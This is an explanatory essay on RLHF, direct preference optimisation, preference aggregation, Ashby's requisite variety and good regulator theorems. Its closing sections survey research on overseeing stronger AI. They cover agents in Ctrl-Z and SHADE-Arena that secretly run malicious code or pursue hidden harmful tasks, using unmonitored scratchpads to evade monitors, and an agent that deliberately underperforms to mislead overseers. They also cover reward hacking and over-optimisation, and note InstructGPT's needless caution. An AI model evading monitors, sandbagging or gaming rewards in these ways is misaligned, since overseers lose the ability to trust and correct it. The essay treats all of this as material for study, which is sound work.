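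People also make mistakes, which makes their preferences harder to infer. A beginner at chess who loses her queen did not want to lose it, but an observer who assumes that she plays well would conclude that she did. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most methods use one of three simple models of behaviour, all of which treat people as optimal apart from some noise, an assumption that is wrong in most situations. One of the three, Boltzmann rationality, applies Luce's rule to actions, so a person usually picks the better action and rarely picks a much worse one. This model allows for random mistakes but not for the consistent mistakes a beginner makes.

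### Comparing video clips

Inverse reinforcement learning also needs somebody who can perform the task. People can recognise a good backflip by a one-legged robot, for example, but they cannot demonstrate one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind therefore asked people to compare examples of behaviour in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

Christiano and colleagues built a system that ran three processes at once. A policy acted in a simulated world, a person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and chose the better one, and a neural network learned to predict those choices with Bradley and Terry's formula. The network's score for each moment then served as the policy's reward. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because a tired judge can press the wrong button even when one clip is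 clearly better.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) tested learning from human comparisons on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, with the true score hidden from the learner. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The games took 5,500 comparisons and gave mixed results. Training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score in Enduro, a racing game in which judges rewarded any progress towards passing another car, but in Qbert the system never cleared the first level. Each result with human judges came from a single run, so small differences mean little. One researcher also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour of the researcher's time and without anyone having to define a backflip.

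In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout it. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A program made the comparisons in this test using the true score, so human error cannot explain the result. Because the early clips showed only a beginner's play, the reward model had learned only part of what matters in the game. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback while the policy is learning.

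### RLHF step by step

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could continue a text but often failed to do what a user asked. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. OpenAI used the same methods, with slightly different data collection, for the first ChatGPT.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, who first wrote examples of good answers. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, using about 13,000 prompts, which are the requests or questions that users type.

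The next step was to train the reward model, on about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this was quicker than presenting each pair separately. For every pair, the training method calculates a loss from the two scores:

loss = −ln P(preferred answer over the other)

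where P comes from Bradley and Terry's formula. If the preferred answer's score is higher by 1.10, the reward model has given the labeller's choice a probability of 75 per cent and the loss is 0.29. If it is lower by 1.10, the probability is 25 per cent and the loss is 1.39. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss.

In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody judged these answers during training. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score for drifting away from the model that had imitated the labellers:

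reward = score − *β* × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

The reward model was trained on answers of a certain kind, and its scores become less reliable as the language model's answers move away from them. The penalty discourages that shift and helps stop the model from repeating the same few answers. *β* sets how much a higher score can change the model, much as the weight on effort limited the controller's corrections in optimal control.

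*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the policy with the highest average reward under this penalty. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(score/*β*), then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the original model gives answer A 10 per cent of the time and answer B 90 per cent, and 75 per cent of judges prefer A, so that A scores 1.10 more than B.

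| *β* | Odds of A multiplied by | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 81 | 90% |

As *β* approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 100 per cent. Training therefore does not reproduce the judges' 75–25 split, and a weak penalty almost eliminates the minority's preferred answer.

Labellers preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Labellers who had supplied no training data liked the answers about as much as the 40 who had, so the model had not simply learned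 the tastes of those 40 people.

Pairs of labellers chose the same answer about 73 per cent of the time. At that rate, even a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would get at least 16 per cent of individual choices wrong. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted about 72 per cent of choices by labellers whose data they were trained on and about 70 per cent of choices by others. To save money, the researchers had only one person judge most comparisons, so they could not tell whether anyone would have disagreed with those judgements.

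The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions, and the company's customers supplied most of the prompts. The researchers acknowledged that these groups shaped the preferences the model learned, and claimed only to have aligned it with a particular group for a particular purpose.

### Direct preference optimisation

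RLHF needs a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning stage that can be slow and unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without both. They rearranged the formula for the best policy to give the score:

score = *β* × ln(new probability / original probability) + a constant for the prompt

Bradley and Terry's formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. A training program can therefore use the language model's probabilities in the loss instead of a reward model's scores, and adjust the language model directly. In the example with *β* at 0.5, the two logarithms must differ by 1.10/0.5, or 2.20, so the odds of A must rise by a factor of nine, from 10 to 50 per cent in probability, as in the table.

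Because the constant cancels, adding 5 to the score of every answer to a medical question changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. The scores therefore cannot show whether a model answers medical questions better than it writes poems, unless they are combined with information from outside the comparisons.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation (DPO) did as well as RLHF or better at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and holding short dialogues. In theory, both methods lead to the same best policy, but only if Bradley and Terry's formula describes how the judges choose and there are enough comparisons. In practice, DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas in RLHF the reward model scores new answers as the language model produces them. DPO therefore lacks this feedback loop, which may matter when the model's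 answers change a lot during training.

### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that DPO became the usual choice for openly published models in late 2023, after developers found that it needed smaller training steps than they had been using, and remained so through 2024. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning has nevertheless continued to prevail because it generally improves models more, though he admits that this is hard to quantify.

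Developers now combine several methods. They first train a model to imitate good answers, as Ouyang and colleagues did. They then use people's preferences, or a model's estimates of them, mainly for qualities that are hard to state, such as tone and helpfulness, and use automatic checks for mathematics and code. DeepSeek used these checks for most of R1's reinforcement learning and added preference reward models in a final stage that combined the two.

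Several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models and then merge their skills into a single model. The final model writes its own answers and learns from how likely the specialists would have been to write each word. Lambert counts nine specialists for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Zhipu's GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before a similar merger.

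These companies all publish technical reports, but Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details, and that ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training. It is well established that leading developers still train on preferences, but it is therefore unclear how much those preferences count compared with the automatic checks.

Many of the judges are now language models, which can compare two answers using written criteria. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced this method in 2022 as Constitutional AI. People write the criteria and check samples of the results. This costs much less than having people compare the answers, but it means they judge most answers only indirectly, through the criteria.

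### Where the feedback loop is

A thermostat's action changes its next input. Standard RLHF lacks this link, as Lambert points out. The model answers a prompt, receives a score and moves on to another prompt from a list, and its answer has no effect on which prompt comes next.

RLHF still uses feedback, but it does so during training. Errors in predicting labellers' choices change the reward model's weights, and the scores given to the language model's answers change the language model's weights. Training can also include a slower loop, in which labellers compare answers from the newly trained model and the developer uses their choices to train the next reward model. Ouyang and colleagues described this loop, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet had any reinforcement learning.

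People therefore usually correct a data set or a reward model rather than the running system. A user who tells a chatbot it has made a mistake may well get a better reply, because the complaint becomes part of the text it responds to. But this is feedback on an action, and the chatbot's weights, and so its policy, normally stay the same until the developer trains it again.

RLHF closely resembles Wiener's 1964 proposal for a translation machine, in which an expert chooses among several versions of each sentence. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers did almost exactly this. But RLHF keeps only the human critic and omits the way for people to take control that Wiener also wanted. The labellers finish their work before most users begin using the model, and they often cannot tell what an answer will be used for.

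Christiano and colleagues do not cite Wiener, and the resemblance does not show that he was their source. They credit Bradley and Terry, Luce, the psychologist Roger Shepard and Arpad Elo, who invented the chess ratings, along with earlier work on reinforcement learning from rankings. Their Pong experiment nonetheless supports Wiener's view that people should stay involved while a machine is learning, because perfectly accurate judgments were not enough when they were all given too early.

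### Assumptions from control and economics

Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF inherited assumptions that were reasonable in the fields it came from but are doubtful when applied to human preferences. It took from control theory the idea that a reward is a fixed function, so that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. This is true of a thermostat's error, but a labeller's standards may change after hundreds of comparisons, and the screen layout can affect which answer people prefer.

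Preference learning took from economics the ideas that people have preferences, that a number can measure them, and that a designer can combine the numbers of different people. Economists dispute all three. Some point out that people have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wishes he didn't want a cigarette. Others doubt that preferences are more than a convenient summary of habits, duties and social pressures. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. The usual way around his theorem is to assume that one person's utility can be compared with another's.

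Some of the criticisms are more damaging than others. If preferences are only a summary of habits and duties, a model that predicts them may still be useful. Labellers' changing standards are a practical problem that a developer could measure by giving them the same pairs again a month later. Combining different people's preferences is a harder problem, because the method can hide it from the people using it.

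Suppose three judges rank three answers:

| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each judge's preferences are consistent, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. McCulloch had described such a cycle in a single nervous system, whereas this one appears only when the judges' votes are combined.

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each answer's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. Every answer takes part in six judgments and wins three, so the three scores must be equal. The reward model predicts an even split on every pair, although the judges split two to one on each. It would give the same scores if all three judges had been indifferent or tossed coins.

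When two answers score equally, however, only the penalty for drifting from the original language model still affects training. If the model gave answer A 80 per cent of the time before training, it still does afterwards, so the internet text it first learned from in effect determines which answer it favours.

Rafailov and colleagues mention another option, the "von Neumann winner", a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. Here it picks each answer a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. That represents the disagreement, but choosing at random would be an odd way to decide what to tell a patient. A developer could also train separate models for different groups, as Ouyang and colleagues suggest, although one group's model may still affect everyone else.

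The approach inherited from economics has another weakness. Reinforcement learning maximises an average score, so it treats scores as utilities that it makes sense to average over risks. But labellers only compare answers, never gambles. If 90 per cent of them prefer A to C, the two scores differ by 2.20 whether C is slightly dull or recommends a fatal dose of a drug, so a policy that sometimes gives C loses the same amount in both cases.

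### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target, so measuring them better would not solve the problem. They say that a preference ranking leaves out the meaning of the values behind it, and that some values may have no common scale for trading them off. They also deny that a rational agent has to maximise expected utility. In their view, an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, such as general assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

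A patient may prefer a reassuring answer about a lump to an accurate one. The reassuring answer would satisfy her preference, but a good medical adviser would give the accurate one. Most patients would agree with that standard if asked about advisers in general.

A comparison can record which answer a labeller preferred without recording why, and Ouyang and colleagues' results include a small example. They told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had picked up the labellers' preference for cautious answers. Labellers had chosen the cautious answer in many comparisons, but the comparisons apparently contained too little information about when caution is appropriate.

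The best reply is that preferences are a usable proxy for value, whatever their philosophical standing. Training on them made InstructGPT more truthful and better at following instructions, and nobody had to settle what value is first. Someone also has to apply a standard such as "be a good medical adviser" to particular answers, and the obvious way to find out which of two answers meets it is to ask a competent person to compare them.

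This reply is right about the method, but it concedes part of the argument. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers followed written instructions about what a helpful, truthful and harmless assistant would do, so their choices were already evidence about a role rather than about what they personally liked. Written criteria for AI judges make the role even more explicit. A developer can accept that the target is a standard and still use comparisons to measure it. The dispute is then about who should write the standard. At present the developer does, with little of the negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want.

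How good a proxy has to be also depends on how strongly training optimizes for it. A reward model that agrees with people on seven pairs in ten can usually pick the better of two ordinary answers. But reinforcement learning searches for the answers that the model scores highest, and these may be unlike any that people have compared.

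## Must a controller match and model what it controls?

A reward model has to cope with whatever answers a language model produces. Ashby studied a general form of this problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, where he asked how many different responses a controller needs to hold something steady against many different disturbances. His answer was the law of requisite variety. In 1970 he and the engineer Roger Conant added that a good controller must also be a model of what it controls. Ashby's law follows from simple counting, but the claim about models is true only in a very weak sense of "model", which later theorems have had to replace with better ones.

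### The law of requisite variety

By "variety" Ashby meant the number of different possibilities. Suppose a room would be at 20 degrees in mild weather with the heater off. The weather can cool it by any whole number of degrees from 0 to 5, and the heater has three settings:

| Cooling by the weather | Heater off | Low (adds 2) | High (adds 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **20** | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | **19** | 21 | 23 |
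| 2 | 18 | **20** | 22 |
| 3 | 17 | **19** | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 18 | **20** |
| 5 | 15 | 17 | **19** |

Each column contains six different temperatures, so leaving the heater on one setting does not reduce the variety. The law depends on different disturbances leading to different outcomes under any fixed response, as they do here. If the heater changes its setting with the weather, as the bold figures show, only two temperatures remain.

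No other way of using the three settings could leave just one. A given temperature appears at most once in each column, so it appears at most three times in the table. Six kinds of weather need six entries, which takes at least 6/3, or two, temperatures. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby preferred logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

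*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

With logarithms to base 2, the example works out to 2.58 − 1.58 = 1 bit, a choice between two outcomes. A Cybernetics Society page gives Ashby's slogan as "only variety can destroy variety".

The law sets a minimum number of outcomes but doesn't guarantee that they are good. A heater whose settings add 10, 12 and 14 degrees would also leave two possible temperatures, but they would be 29 and 30 degrees.

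The law also becomes weaker when the same outcome can appear more than once in a column. If good insulation made the six kinds of weather feel like three, each temperature could appear twice in a column, and three settings might be enough to hold a single temperature. A tortoise's shell works like the insulation, turning many different blows into the same small disturbance. Ashby allowed for repeated outcomes by subtracting a further term, log *k*, when an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column.

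Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* uses a bacterium to argue that variety can also fall without matching variety in the regulator. The bacterium can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in quite complex surroundings. This example limits the law's reach without refuting it, because the law assumes that different disturbances need different responses, and moving away is the right response to many different dangers. The bacterium also acts repeatedly, and ten choices between two actions make 1,024 different sequences.

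A regulator cannot match its response to a disturbance it has no information about, so Ashby concluded that its capacity to regulate is limited by its capacity to receive and pass on information. In a problem he set his readers, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, but the divisions' manoeuvres can amount to 10 million, so the general cannot respond to every one. He may not need to, since many of the manoeuvres may not affect the battle.

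### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, wanted to show that making a model is a necessary part of regulation and not just a useful one. In their theorem, the state of the system and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. A regulator is successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

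*H* = −Σ *p*(outcome) log₂ *p*(outcome)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are. It is 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely, 0.81 if they occur 75 and 25 per cent of the time, and 0 if the same outcome always occurs.

Suppose that when the weather cools the room by 2 degrees, the heater is sometimes on low, which gives 20 degrees, and sometimes off, which gives 18. Across all weather, one of these temperatures occurs at least as often as the other. If the heater produced that one more often in this weather, the frequencies of the two temperatures would become more unequal and the entropy would fall. A regulator with the lowest possible entropy therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It could mix responses that lead to the same outcome, but the simplest such regulator uses only one response in each state.

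This is nearly the whole proof that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. In mathematical terms, its response is a function of the state. In the example, the function is "off" for 0 or 1 degrees of cooling, "low" for 2 or 3, and "high" for 4 or 5. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping".

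Conant and Ashby's theorem requires less of a model than people usually expect. A traveller can work out from a map where the river is, but nobody can tell from a heater's "low" setting whether the weather is cooling the room by 2 degrees or 3. Their abstract describes the regulator as "isomorphic" with the system, which normally means a one-to-one match, but the theorem allows many states to share one response.

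All the states can even share the same response. A reader commenting on John Wentworth's later criticism of the theorem imagined a city whose streets fill with rubbish unless somebody intervenes. Because intervening sometimes fails, only doing nothing makes the result fully predictable. By the 1970 definition, a regulator that does nothing is therefore a good one and a model of the city. Another reader replied that "regulator" here means something that keeps outcomes regular, not something that produces good ones. That reading is fair, since Conant and Ashby openly chose entropy over two other measures of success, one of which was whether the outcome falls within a set of good events. But if "regulator" means only that, the theorem gives its title little support.

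Conant and Ashby recognised part of the problem. They wrote that "model" and "isomorphism" had so many definitions that it might seem one could "make practically any assertion one likes" and adjust the definitions to make it true. They also accepted that some of the best regulators are not models, though these are more complicated than they need to be. Even so, they concluded that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment, and that their theorem founded a "theoretical neurology". The proof does not support this conclusion about the brain if a model is something the brain could use to predict or plan.

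The theorem also fits the thermostat awkwardly. Conant and Ashby were mainly interested in regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance before it has any effect. They called correction by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because the error has to occur first. When icy air blows past a cow, for example, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. They said that the theorem covers control by error too, but that the regulator is then a model in a weaker sense.

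According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the original paper has more than 1,700 citations, although people still dispute what it shows. Some uses of the theorem are very loose. For example, the Cybernetics Society's page claims that a table must contain a model of itself to persist.

### Wentworth's criticism and repair

Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the theorem's original paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a mathematical paper. He said its claim is "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem*, another online post, calls the main theorem correct but trivial.

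In Wentworth's repair, the regulator receives its information in two stages. Suppose a caretaker hears a weather forecast in the morning and can keep only a note of it. In the afternoon he gets a task and has to rely on the note. If the task is always to set the three-position heater, he only needs to write down "off", "low" or "high". If he may have to set any of several heaters with different steps, he may need to record exactly how much cooling to expect. If the forecast is uncertain and he may have to accept or refuse bets on the weather at any odds, he has to record the probability of each kind of weather.

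The repaired theorem generalizes this. It assumes that the regulator performs as well as possible, and that any difference in what it knows about the system would change the best action in at least one of the tasks it might receive. The regulator's memory must then contain all the information about the system that its observations provided. If the regulator stores no more than it needs, its memory contains that information and nothing else. Wentworth also changed the regulator's aim from low entropy to high expected utility and let it be uncertain about the state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes a smaller change, keeping the aim of low entropy but allowing imperfect knowledge.

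This is a much better sense of "model", because with a variety of tasks the regulator must keep information that no single task would require. In a neural network, the training data correspond to the forecast, the weights to the note, and a new input to the afternoon's task. One reader took the theorem to show that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their surroundings. That may be true, but the theorem assumes perfect performance, which training does not guarantee. It also covers only how much information the memory holds, not how that information is arranged or whether anyone could read it.

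### The internal model principle

The control engineers Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham had proved a stricter result in 1976. Their internal model principle is about controllers that remove an error completely and keep doing so when the system changes slightly.

Suppose a room loses 2 degrees at every step, and the heater adds half the gap between the room and its set point. The heater adds 2 degrees only when the gap is 4, so the room settles 4 degrees too cold, just as Simon's factory settled at too low a stock. Now suppose the heater also adds a tenth of the gap to a running total at each step and supplies that total as extra heat. The total keeps changing as long as there is a gap, so the room can settle only when the gap is zero. By then the total has reached 2 degrees, which is what the room loses at each step.

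A designer could instead have the heater add a fixed 2 degrees, but this works only while the heater performs exactly as expected. If the heater weakens by a tenth, a gap of about 0.4 degrees returns, whereas the running total would rise to about 2.2 and remove the gap.

For linear systems, whose responses double when their inputs double, Francis and Wonham proved that such a controller must receive feedback about the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. A running total can hold a constant value, so it can copy a constant loss of heat. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls regularly, the controller needs a component that can oscillate at the same frequency.

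An engineer can find this model inside the controller, unlike Conant and Ashby's. But it represents only the pattern of the disturbance, not the whole room. A controller that is allowed to leave a small error does not need it.

### Beliefs in the eye of an observer

*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) points out that the 1970 theorem assumes the regulator knows the state of the system perfectly. An animal or a robot must rely on its senses and memory. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proved that whenever such an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them when it senses something.

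In a simple model, a room warms by 1 degree per step with the heating on and cools by 1 degree per step with it off. A thermostat switches the heating off at 21 degrees and on at 19. An observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. Each belief is true whenever the thermostat is in that state, and a reading of 19 or 21 changes one belief into the other.

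The theorem is broad because it requires little. Nothing inside the thermostat has to represent the room, since the observer supplies the interpretation. The beliefs can also be trivial. If a device works whatever happens around it, an observer can say it believes only that the world is in some state or other. Virgo and colleagues therefore preserve the idea that every good regulator has a model by no longer treating the model as part of the regulator.

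### Recovering the environment from an agent's choices

AI researchers usually mean something more specific by a "world model", but their definitions vary. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers models that predict how a situation will change, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues use the term for estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

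They proved that anyone who knows the policy of a sufficiently capable agent can work out these probabilities from it. The agent must be able to pursue many goals, including sequences of up to *n* subgoals and choices between two sequences. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

Suppose a robot gets up a slippery ramp on 70 per cent of its attempts. To find this number, an experimenter asks it to choose between two goals for ten attempts, succeeding at most six times or succeeding more than six times. The robot must signal its choice by its first action. The chance of at most six successes is 35 per cent, so a capable robot chooses "more than six". The chance of at most seven is 62 per cent, so if the dividing line moves to seven, it chooses "at most seven". This switch shows that the median number of successes is seven, so the experimenter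 can infer a probability of about 0.7 without looking inside the robot.

If the true probability is *P*, Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate is no larger than

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

| True probability | Subgoals (*n*) | Failure rate (*δ*) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
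| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

An agent that handles longer sequences must therefore contain more accurate information, even if it fails quite often. However, the last row shows that when an event has a 1 per cent chance, the error can be twice the probability, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about rare events, including disasters.

When an agent must achieve its goal with its very next action, knowing its best action tells us only that this action is more likely to work than the others, not how likely. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can derive useful limits on these probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is perfect. So a controller can be very good at immediate goals without containing a world model in their sense.

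They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to pursue longer sequences.

The proof makes strong assumptions: the environment has a finite number of states, its probabilities never change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the agent always sees which state it is in. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), argues for the same conclusion without the last assumption. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that the agent uses the information to plan.

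"General Agents Contain World Models" concludes that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, because any such agent must learn how its environment works. This is right about the information an agent must have, but it does not show that engineers must build in a separate world model, since the theorem applies however the agent was trained. The result is still much stronger than Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, which the paper criticises because it would count a policy of taking the same action in every state as a model. The probabilities recovered from a capable agent's policy must also be close to the real ones, whereas the beliefs in Savage's theorem may be false.

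### Can a weaker overseer control a stronger system?

Ashby applied his law to politics. He argued that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only that of one man, although people commonly said his control was total. A similar argument suggests that people, or small AI models they trust, cannot control a much more capable AI, because it can do more different things than they can respond to.

The law is proved, but this use of it is only an analogy until somebody specifies the disturbances, responses and outcomes and checks that the law's condition holds. In oversight the condition often fails. Suppose a model can write a million different programs and a reviewer can either run or reject each one. If the only outcomes that matter are harm and no harm, rejecting any of the programs leads to the same outcome, no harm, so the reviewer does not need a million responses. But rejecting everything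 makes the model useless, so the reviewer needs to know which programs are harmful.

Ashby's law concerns how many responses a controller has, not how hard it is to find out which one is right. A simple program can check a formal proof that it could never have discovered, so a weak overseer sometimes has an easy job. Whether a long program contains a hidden flaw is also a yes-or-no question, but the overseer may get it wrong every time. Both tasks allow only two responses, yet the overseer's lesser ability matters when reviewing the program and hardly at all when checking the proof.

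Overseers can also make their task easier. A developer who runs a model without internet access prevents it from doing many things, including some useful ones. Other models can read more of its output than a person could, much as extra signallers would help Ashby's general, but somebody then has to decide whether to trust those models.

An overseer who wants to prevent harmful programs from running needs information about those programs. Understanding how the AI thinks is one possible source, but the theorems about models do not show that it is a necessary one. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract a capable agent's world model and use it to check the agent's plans. Their guarantee covers only agents that do well at the goals they are given, so an agent that deliberately chose badly during the extraction could mislead the experimenter.

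We therefore need experiments to find out how well weaker overseers do. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to deceive or defeat its overseer. They measured how the results changed with the models' general ability and fitted curves to them. They then used the curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the stronger system was 400 rating points ahead, a gap that in chess means odds of 10 to 1 in the stronger player's favour.

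| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding back doors in code | 10.0% |
| War games | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for larger gaps. Because the gap is the same in every row, the large difference between debate and the other games must come from their tasks and rules. This suggests that the form of oversight matters a great deal, but a developer could not rely on any of these four.

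Overseers did better when they could restrict what the stronger model did. In *Ctrl-Z*, Aryan Bhatt and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent 257 system administration tasks and had it try to secretly download and run malicious code. A weaker, trusted model rated how suspicious each action looked. If an action looked suspicious, the system asked the agent for the same step again, compared the versions and blocked the dangerous ones. The best version of this method reduced successful attacks from 58 to 7 per cent and reduced an honest agent's performance by 5 per cent. Seven per cent would still be far too high if a single attack could do irreparable damage.

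The result also depends on what the overseer can see. In *SHADE-Arena*, Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues (2025) gave agents an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. The most successful agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed both without being caught in 27 per cent of cases when its slightly older predecessor was the monitor. The other 73 per cent include attempts in which the agent failed at one of the tasks, so they do not all count as successes for the monitor. The agents relied heavily on reasoning in a scratchpad that the monitor could not read.

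## Does current evidence bear out Wiener's warning about purposes and interruption?

Wiener's 1960 warning contains two testable claims: a machine will pursue the purpose its makers stated even where that differs from what they intended, and people may be unable to step in before the machine does harm. Training experiments and tests of recent models support the first claim well. Support for the second comes mainly from a few incidents in 2026, when AI systems acted before the people responsible for them had worked out what was happening.

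### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

A system is reward hacking when it earns its reward in a way the designer did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post about a security breach by the company's own models, includes an old example from a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the program to race, but it learned to earn valid points by collecting the same targets again and again instead of finishing the course.

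Over-optimisation is a more gradual fault. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the range in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward, and cites Wiener's 1960 article for this concern.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in the setting used for InstructGPT. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used it to judge 100,000 pairs of answers, trained other, mostly much smaller, reward models on those judgments, and optimised a language model against these proxies. At each stage they could compare the proxy score with the gold score.

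In one method, called best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. A larger *n* means a harder search, and it moves the chosen answers further from the model's usual ones. Gao and colleagues measured this movement by a distance *d*, the square root of a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

*d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

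The gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *α* sets how fast the score rises at first and *β* sets how soon the gain wears off. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and then falls. With invented values of 2 for *α* and 0.5 for *β*, the best search uses about 150 answers:

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
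| 148 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.91 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so somebody who watched only that score would see steady improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, which a slightly different formula describes.

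Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose each proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, with variances *S* and *N*. If both follow a bell curve, each extra point of proxy score raises the average true score by *S*/(*S*+*N*) of a point, the same fraction as in the Wiener filter. The average true score then rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Since the gold score fell, either the noise did not follow a bell curve or the proxy was systematically wrong about unusual answers.

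Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but at any given distance from that model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

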